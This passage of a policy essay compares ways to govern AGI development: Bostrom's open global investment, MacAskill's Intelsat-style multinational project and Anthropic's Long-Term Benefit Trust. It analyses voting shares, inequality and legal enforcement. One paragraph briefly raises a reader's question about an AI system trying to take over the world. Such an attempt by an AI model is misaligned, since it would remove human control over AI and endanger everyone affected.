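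Second, wide ownership would give powerful people an interest in keeping the peace. Politicians and wealthy families who held shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Rival countries could share in the profits and have some influence, so they might feel less need to race. Bostrom thinks this might reduce the urgency or scale of their own projects, though he does not expect America's rivals to abandon them at present. If everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous, a stake in the leading company might persuade a rival to stop.

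Anthropic's share sale was a partial test of how open such companies can be. The company considered offering individuals up to 20% of the shares on sale (Dina, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, 2026). Small investors in Europe, Australia and Japan could take part, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But several banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing American arms-trade rules, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (*Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая*, 2026). Much the same had happened when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares in June (The Business Times, *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms*, 2026).

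The banks turned away investors from the country whose participation matters most to the argument about racing. Bostrom foresaw that investors from countries with strained relations with the United States might need special waivers. Without such waivers, the sale spread ownership mostly among countries that were unlikely to race against the United States anyway.

His third reason is that the model is realistic. AI companies and their investors would probably prefer it to nationalisation or to a joint international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It could start quickly because it needs no treaty and little public money. Anthropic, which was private when he wrote, has since sold shares to the public without any new law or treaty, which partly supports his view.

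However, founders often avoid going public because they would have to disclose more and might lose control. Bostrom suggested special share classes as a solution, and Anthropic used one that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Opening a company to investors is realistic partly because founders can keep control.

### Whether the model is more equal than a national project

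A government project run by the United States alone would leave out 95.8% of the world's population, so Bostrom disputes the common assumption that it would be fairer than a company. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

To calculate the Gini coefficient, we line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. Suppose a fraction p of people hold everything in equal amounts. The curve stays at zero until it reaches them, then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with base p and height 1, so B is p/2 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − p.

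If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any part of it, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. No standard database measures this figure, so he starts from 0.89, the coefficient for all wealth, and raises it because share ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general. The coefficient would also be 0.90 to 0.92 if 8 to 10% of humanity held everything equally, which is about twice as many people as in the American case. By this measure, open investment is more equal than a national project.

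But the estimate covers shares in all the world's companies. Founders, early investors and large technology companies may own much more of an AI developer than of the average firm, so the developer's ownership could easily be less equal.

The comparison also assumes that votes are proportional to shares. If a handful of people hold a fraction s of the votes, and the Gini coefficient for everyone else's votes is G, the overall coefficient is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − G). If a few founders own all the class C shares in the invented company, and the other votes are as unequal as world share ownership, at 0.91, the overall coefficient is about 0.99, which is more unequal than the national project. The company and the national project are equally unequal when the founders hold about 53% of the votes, close to the founders' 50.1% at Anthropic.

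Bostrom applies the same figure to both financial gains and influence, but a person with 50.1% of the shares gets about half of the profits and can win every ordinary vote. He points out that influence over a national project would also be less equal than the calculation assumes. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

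Financial gains, however, are easy to redistribute. If Americans kept 95% of the gains from a national project and everyone else shared the other 5% equally, the coefficient would fall to about 0.91, the same as for open investment. Bostrom replies that many governments would tax an investor-owned company's profits and spend the money on their citizens. That is a fair point, but the result then depends heavily on what governments do with the money.

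Finally, the coefficient does not measure how many people own nothing. It would be 0.90 if a tenth of humanity owned everything in equal amounts and the other nine-tenths owned nothing. It would also be 0.90 if the richest 1% owned 91% and everyone else shared the remaining 9% equally. The difference between owning nothing and owning something matters a great deal to the girl in Azerbaijan, but we can't tell from the estimate for world share ownership which case is closer to the truth.

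Bostrom is right that a project under one country's control is not automatically more inclusive. But his figures don't show that open investment would spread influence more equally, because shareholders' influence depends on the voting rules.

### Objections and replies

One commenter objected that selling shares is an arbitrary way to choose who will hold such power, because it rewards wealth rather than wisdom or commitment to the public good. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less over an American government project or a company that did not sell shares to the public. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf and decide democratically how to vote.

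This is a good answer to someone who prefers nationalisation, but a weaker one to someone who wants a more equal version of the same model, such as one that caps each person's votes. Buying shares for the poor would also be expensive. Before the sale, Anthropic set the top of its valuation range at $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, 1% of the company would have cost $14 billion, and the founders could still have outvoted the buyer.

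Many people would own their shares through funds, which usually cast the votes themselves. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Bostrom compares this delegated voting to representative democracy. But citizens can vote their representatives out, while a saver who dislikes how a fund votes can usually only move her money.

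Wei Dai, a computer scientist, objected that the model would legitimise the wealth and influence of founders and early investors who, in his view, had made a catastrophe more likely. He said he had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for this reason when it was worth $1 billion. Bostrom answered that governments should be reluctant to take money from people who had followed the existing rules, but could still raise taxes on extreme gains, for example by 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate did not approach 100%. Such a tax would reduce the founders' benefit rights but not their control rights.

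Other readers doubted that the United States would keep its promises to investors. One thought that President Trump had made its guarantees worthless. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American assets and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not high by historical standards, which suggests that investors trust the country's basic financial commitments. But AGI shareholders would need the government to leave alone what might be the most important company in the world, and investors' confidence that it will pay its debts is weak evidence that it would do so.

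Another objection is that a Chinese company could offer investors much less legal protection. Bostrom thinks this makes a Chinese version of the model less likely but no less desirable. This is true by his definition, which excludes companies whose investors lack reliable protection. In practice, then, the argument from property law works only in countries where courts can restrain the government.

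The arrangement could be hard to end. Bostrom intends it for the period before AI becomes far more capable than people, after which society may need to rethink governance altogether. One reader worried that the company and its owners would by then be too powerful to reform. The safeguards against expropriation would add to the difficulty, because they would also obstruct a later government with good reasons for taking control.

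The most serious complaint is that the model does little about safety. When a reader asked what it would do if an AI system tried to take over the world, Bostrom said that it did not particularly address this, but that no governance model did. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed, arguing that governments could agree to halt development before anyone built such a system. Bostrom accepts that his model does not suit people who want to stop AGI completely. It is a way to govern AGI development, and his paper does not discuss whether anyone should develop AGI.

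That limit matters for legitimacy. Another reader argued that most people have never consented to the risk, and shares do not solve this. Investors can profit from the risk and vote on how to manage it, but only after someone else has decided to take it.

The model offers two indirect benefits for safety. A single leading company would face less pressure to cut corners, and the dual veto would let either the company or the host government stop a dangerous release. But shareholders may want a quick release for the profits, and the government may want one to stay ahead of a rival country. If both are in a hurry, neither will use its veto.

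## The case for joint control by many countries

Other governments may want to stop a release that both the company and its host government favour. Joint control would give them a vote on the release, which open global investment would not.

### Why governments might share control

One argument is that the risks cross borders. The Kenyan government, for example, can do little at home to protect hospitals from a model released in the United States. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited cross-border risks at a press conference in September 2026, when he said that governments must coordinate as well as protect their own citizens from AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

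Another argument for joint control is that American voters can authorise their government to take a risk on their own behalf, but not on behalf of everyone else. Guterres has called for countries exposed to AI to have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). This resembles the all-affected principle, with countries in place of individuals. Using countries makes the boundary problem easier, because they already have recognised governments that can vote. But a government may not represent its people, and a dictator's vote on a release would give his subjects no say in it.

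A third reason to share control is the danger of dictatorship. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, who write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argue that if AGI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build it could gain the power to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then in effect be a world government. They think company governance is unfit for that role because it wasn't designed to restrain political power. They want several governments in charge, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

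They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If n leaders would have to work together to turn the project into a dictatorship, the chance that all of them would want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

The calculation treats the leaders as independent. If the same political movement came to power in several countries at once, the risk would be closer to 20%. Also, n is the number of governments that must cooperate, which may be far smaller than the number of members. It is 1 if one country can decide alone, no matter how many others belong.

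### The UN, CERN and Intelsat as models

A project led by the United Nations would have the widest membership. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill accepts that it would be more legitimate than a project run by a small group of democracies, and more likely to include China. But he considers it less feasible. It would require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and a dispute in the Security Council, where five countries have a veto, could paralyse it.

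CERN is a smaller group of countries that fund research together. Each member has one vote on its council, however much it pays. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AGI laboratory could pool money and scientists in the same way, but publishing everything would give anyone access to dangerous models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a highly secure laboratory instead. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else.

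MacAskill prefers to copy Intelsat, which gave more votes to the countries that used it more.

| | UN-led project | CERN | Early Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every country | Twelve European countries at first | The US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia at first |
| Votes | One per country in the General Assembly, five vetoes in the Security Council | One per country | In proportion to use, with a US majority |
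| Speed | One powerful opponent can stall it | Four years from a UNESCO resolution to a treaty in force | Two years from an American law to a signed agreement |
| Secrecy | Hard to keep among so many members | Little, since it publishes its results | Members shared technical data, but US export rules held back military technology |

### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it had a large technical lead, and its allies put no substantial pressure on it to share. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress passed a law that set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a global system with other countries.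 The president chose three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

Within a month, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the talks. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, and they expected poorer countries to demand one vote each. In August 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months later.

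Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return received a share of the earnings and free access to inventions and technical data. Votes depended on use, which the negotiators first estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT also managed the system.

Even so, the United States could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then overrule Europe on these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

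The Europeans accepted these terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could cast no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management by 1979. Each country had one vote in a new assembly. A second body weighted votes by use, and a board oversaw daily management.

The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for more than a decade. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to court developing countries with satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

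This history is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology, and even give up its majority. But the Americans expected their technical lead to shrink, and cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same bargain. Armed forces also had their own classified satellites, so Intelsat did not have to share the most sensitive technology. The military and civilian uses of AGI would be much harder to separate.

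One difference favours America's allies. The United States needed their consent for ground stations and radio frequencies, but it did not need their technology. To build advanced AI, it depends on chips from Taiwan, and the makers of those chips depend on machines from the Netherlands.

### MacAskill's design

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important suppliers to the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

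The members would own the project in fixed proportions.

| Holders | Share of ownership | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | None stated for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members or trained very large models without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

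The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. This would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill would accept that if it gave the project a large enough lead to pause at dangerous moments.

He also wants physical checks on the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use the model unless six of them agreed.

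### Who would hold the power

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States, with 52% of the vote, could pass these alone and could block any decision.

In MacAskill's main proposal, major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, what limits to place on its values and which company to hire. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67% of the votes, which is just enough. If one of the eight refused, the rest would probably need votes from countries that bought shares later. Any four founders could block a major decision, because only five would be left to consent. The United States could also block one alone, since the others would fall far short of two-thirds without it.

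The hospital-software model could therefore stay unreleased if New Zealand, Canada, Japan and Germany objected, which is a stronger outside check than shareholders have under open global investment. By MacAskill and Hadshar's formula, the chance that six leaders would all want to misuse a major decision is 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01%. But the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those is still 20%. They include choosing the project's managers, setting its budget and starting to train a more powerful model, none of which is on the list of major decisions. The United States would only have to follow a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved.

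These figures count every share as a voting share, but companies' shares would carry no votes, and non-members' shares might not either. If non-voting shares were excluded, the American percentage of the votes would rise.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|
| All of them | 52/100 = 52% |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy all of it | 52/77 = 67.5% |
| Only those of the nine founders | 52/67 = 77.6% |

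The United States would have two-thirds of the votes once 22% of the shares carried no votes. Under the main proposal, it would still need five other founders to agree to a major decision. But the draft treaty leaves out that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The project would then fail the test that the people restrained by the rules should not be able to rewrite them.

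The result is very different if voteless shares stay in the total. Suppose again that only the nine founders can vote. They have 67% between them and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than about a third of a percentage point could block a major decision, and the eight smaller founders would average almost 2% each. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to ownership but does not say which way to count them. Depending on the method, the United States could have full control or nearly every founder could have a veto. Negotiators could solve the problem by restoring the founders' rule and defining two-thirds as a share of the votes that members can cast. They could also cap the American share, as Intelsat's members did in 1973.

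### Objections and MacAskill's replies

The design excludes most of humanity from the main decisions. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people, and each American would have about four times as much voting weight as a citizen of another founder. MacAskill himself calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks the United States would refuse to join on more equal terms.

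He and Hadshar also argue that a global democracy would add less than it seems. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. The number matters to them because a wider range of moral views makes it more likely that some of the people in charge are thoughtful. They add that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

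This is a reasonable argument about avoiding the worst outcomes, but it does not address the complaint about the right to decide. The Kenyan patient has no more say in a release when nine governments approve it than when one does. Her country might receive some money. If about 190 countries shared the reserved 10%, half equally and half by population, Kenya would get roughly 0.06% of the profits, or about $600 million (some $10 per Kenyan) for every $1 trillion.

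A second objection is that committees are slow. MacAskill would start with few members and let them influence few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core idea, with the United States in charge from day to day. This is a convincing answer on speed, but it weakens the protection against dictatorship, since a project that one country runs daily depends heavily on that country's leader. Setting up the project would also take time. Intelsat took two years, which was quick for a treaty but could be too long if AGI is close.

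More members also mean more people who could leak or steal a model. MacAskill concedes that a model could be harder to secure than in a purely American project, though security would probably be better than in a private company. To protect the model, he relies on the Five Eyes countries' experience of sharing secrets and on dividing the encrypted weights. Dividing encrypted weights protects a stored model better than one in use, because computers normally need the unencrypted weights to run it.

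That gap matters most if the United States breaks the agreement. American troops could occupy the data centres on American soil while a model was running there. The shutdown switches are supposed to deter this, but MacAskill admits in a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), another posting of the same proposal, that the United States might not accept them. He offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own, but the United States would still have its chips if the other founders destroyed theirs. The United States cut Britain off from atomic cooperation in 1946, which gives the other founders good reason to insist on the stronger version.

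Other countries might have enough bargaining power to get joint control. MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies could form a coalition, then threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or supply China instead. By agreeing, the United States would gain cheaper financing, foreign talent and secure supplies of chips. He acknowledges that countries are far from making such threats now, but expects this to change if leaders come to believe that AGI is near and that whoever lacks it could lose all power.

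Some critics reject the idea of a single project. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's article argued that a world with one centre of power has a single point of failure, and preferred a system that could survive many failures at once. Another expected officials who controlled AGI to use it for their own benefit, just as a company's managers might. MacAskill lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the proposal's drawbacks compared with well-regulated private companies. He has become more hesitant about it since first writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself only moderately fast and that commercial incentives will make it safe. If he is right, the argument from dictatorship loses much of its force, but the arguments about cross-border harm and the right to decide do not.

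### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had agreed to share control of an AI developer. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed a text published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reached certain capabilities. Such an institution would be closer to an inspectorate than to a jointly owned laboratory. Kenya's president signed, but the leaders of the United States and China did not.

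Two days later the Security Council discussed AI and heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In the same month, President Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to a brief mention in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

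France then hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the American treasury secretary took part in the talks.

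The signatories of the Paris Call promised to develop common methods for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers also agreed to build in ways to shut down their own models, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". But the declaration set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. The companies would operate the shutdown mechanisms themselves, so no foreign government gained the power to stop a release. If the signatories keep their promises, the declaration will do more to help outsiders find out about risks than to help them act on them.

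Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

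The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. In the same speech, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) summarises, he recommended two existing UN initiatives. One is a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice, and the other is a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. Neither can block a release, but countries would need shared evidence before they could agree on when to block one.

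The autumn's declarations also brought together much of the coalition MacAskill wants. Of the eight countries he would have as founders alongside the United States, all except New Zealand and South Korea signed the September call, the Paris Call or both. One of the signatories, the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips. But neither text contains a threat to withhold anything from the United States or a proposal to build AI together.

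## The case for trustees bound to a public mission

Governments that share control of an AI project may all want to hurry because, like investors, they are afraid of falling behind. Supporters of trusteeship would therefore give the deciding votes to people who gain nothing from a fast release and have a legal duty to serve a stated purpose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to do this at a leading AI developer.

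### Why people with no stake should decide

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic begins with externalities, the costs and benefits that a deal creates for people who are not part of it. Customers, workers and suppliers can refuse terms they dislike, but the general public can't, because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic expects ordinary company governance to serve the public less well as externalities grow, and it thinks AI's externalities may be larger than any before.

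Governments normally deal with externalities by passing laws, but Anthropic argued that AI was advancing too fast for laws and social norms to keep up. Anthropic did not accuse voters or politicians of bad motives, but other supporters of trusteeship could add an argument about incentives that economists often make for independent central banks. A politician facing an election may want cheap loans now, even if they cause inflation later. The same politician might also welcome an AI model that speeds up growth, and leave the risks to a successor.

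Directors also have incentives to serve shareholders, who elect them and can remove or sue them. Companies often pay directors in shares. If all these pressures favour profit, giving the board a formal public mission may change little. Anthropic therefore wanted people other than investors to choose some of its directors, and eventually most of them.

Shareholders can gain on average from a release that does more harm than good, because victims bear any losses that the company cannot pay for. A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to ignore the victims. But she gains nothing by protecting them, and founders, investors and staff with shares may press her to approve the release. Her reason to protect the victims has to come from her character or from a duty that somebody can enforce.

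### The public benefit corporation

American law offers three main ways to bind an organisation to a mission, and they differ most in who can sue when the people in charge neglect that mission.

| Legal form | What the people in charge must serve | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
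| Charity | Its charitable purpose | Mainly the state's attorney general |
| Purpose trust | The purpose in the trust document | An enforcer chosen by the document or a court |

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may help other groups only as a means to that end. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to control a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interests against the price.

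Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, confirmed this in July 2026, in its first decision on the duties of such directors. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was short of cash. A committee of its directors accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, but the judge held that the committee did not have to put the best price above everything else. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that he dismissed the case under a rule that protects directors if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

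The ruling helps a cautious board. If Anthropic's directors delayed the hospital-software model to protect patients, investors would find it hard to sue them for the lost profit. But the rule would also help directors who studied the danger to patients and released the model anyway. The duty to balance lets directors put the public first but does little to make them do so.

It is still uncertain how little weight directors can give the public. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the shareholders mainly complained about the search for a better offer and did not challenge how the committee balanced all three interests, so the court did not have to decide what happens when directors neglect the public.

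### Whether a foreign government could sue

Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue in American courts if a public benefit corporation did too little for its mission. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows such a suit only by shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares if that is less. An earlier version of the rule, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the threshold only to suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, but the current version applies it to every action to enforce the duty to balance.

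Listing a very valuable company's shares greatly lowers the ownership threshold. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 2% holding in Anthropic would cost $28 billion. The threshold for a listed company is $2 million, which is 14,000 times lower. Kenya's government could easily afford that, and several small investors could pool their holdings to reach it.

A Kenyan patient with no shares could not sue to enforce the mission, even if the release had harmed her. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they are affected by the company's conduct or have an interest in the public benefit. She might still sue the company for negligence under ordinary law, but she would have to prove that its model had contributed to the attack on her hospital.

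Her government could bring the case on the company's behalf as a shareholder, but only if it owned shares when the directors made the decision. Buying them after the attack would be too late. It would also have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. Directors do not have a conflict just because they own shares in the company.

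Even a government that won in court might not collect damages from the directors. The statute does not normally treat a failure to balance competing interests as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest, and Delaware companies commonly exempt directors from paying damages for lesser failings. A judge could order the company to stop a release, but the government would have to learn of the plan in time. A public benefit corporation has to report on its mission only every two years, and just to shareholders, unless its own rules require more.

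Bostrom is therefore right that a foreign government could sue, but the threat of a lawsuit would not restrain a careful board much. A government that wants to influence a release would probably have more success using its power over what the company sells in its territory.

### Charities and purpose trusts

A charity has no shareholders whose interests it must balance against its mission, and it cannot pay out profits to owners. Its beneficiaries may be too numerous or too hard to identify to bring a lawsuit themselves, especially if the charity exists to benefit humanity, so American states make their attorneys general responsible for enforcing the mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reminded attorneys general that they could protect OpenAI's charitable purpose on behalf of its beneficiaries, and warned that a proposed restructuring would end that power.

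Voters in Delaware and in California, where OpenAI is based, elect their attorneys general, so a charity's mission has a defender who answers to the public. But the Kenyan patient has no vote in either state. An attorney general can stop a charity from abandoning its purpose, but will find it harder to challenge an honest decision about how to pursue it.

The purpose trust is the least familiar of the three. In an ordinary trust, one person gives property to trustees, who must manage it for someone else's benefit. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandchildren and the trustees misuse it, the grandchildren can sue. In a purpose trust, the trustees must manage the property to serve a goal instead of particular people. Delaware allows a purpose trust for any goal that is not impossible to achieve, charitable or not.

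Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust that elects directors through a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that registered its shares for sale, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the trust's purpose matches it.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, so someone else must hold them to the purpose. Delaware calls this person an enforcer. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the trust document can name an enforcer, and otherwise a court appoints one. People with more than a general public interest in the purpose can also ask the court to appoint or replace an enforcer.

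The Kenyan patient could argue that her injury gives her such an interest, but the trust document can take away any resulting right to enforce the trust. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB 103* (2025) also lets the document give that right exclusively to the enforcer or someone else.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design and draft Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust document lets it be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are the parties that the trustees should restrain. Shareholders have much more reason to sue trustees who give up too much profit for safety than trustees who allow a profitable but dangerous release.

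The trustees also depend on the company for information. They can ask for anything reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to its value.

### The objection to guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed what he called guardianship, an idea going back to Plato of rule by a small group who supposedly know best and can be trusted to act well. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that governing requires moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Even wise guardians may start to serve themselves once nobody can remove them.

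Dahl objected to giving experts the final say, but not to relying on them. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still refuse the treatment or find another doctor. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had in effect given up the final say in decisions about nuclear war.

Anthropic's trustees fit his description fairly well. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect their own successors and must consult the company first. Elected governments have no part in choosing them, unlike members of the European Commission, so a trustee's authority traces back only to the company.

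Morley and colleagues compare how trustees choose their successors to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose theirs. But governments license hospitals and can close dangerous ones, and some patients can go elsewhere. People who bear the risk of a released model usually cannot avoid it by choosing another developer.

The mission is so broad that trustees could cite the long-term benefit of humanity to support either a quick release, because of the medicines it would bring, or a long delay, because of the danger. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit. Trustees who made their careers in central banking or global health may be less prone to this, but the public cannot replace them if they are wrong.

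### Guardians who do too much

Investors can replace the trustees, however. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it chose. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

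Fried and Reiter approve of the kill switch because they think guardians can do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the mission.

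Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter find the same pattern in the attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

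Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and the first is open to another reading because Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business upset investors in the same period for different reasons. The directors failed partly because Unilever could reverse their decision, so someone who favours trusteeship could conclude that guardians need more secure powers.

A kill switch makes trustees answer to investors. If investors can use it easily, trustees cannot restrain them for long, but if investors can hardly ever use it, the trustees come closer to the guardians Dahl warned about. Anthropic raises the majority required to use it as the trust gains power, so the trustees become harder to remove just as their decisions start to matter more.

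### Central banks, courts and foundations

Democracies already give unelected people a lot of power. Central bankers set interest rates, and judges can strike down laws that most voters support. The chair of Anthropic's trust made the comparison with central banks when Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026. According to Anthropic, the chair described the expertise, independence and judgement Bernanke showed at the Fed as the standard for trustees.

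The comparison with central banks supports one part of the case. People who do not face an election can sometimes make unpopular decisions that turn out well, and few people think a central bank is illegitimate merely because voters do not choose its head.

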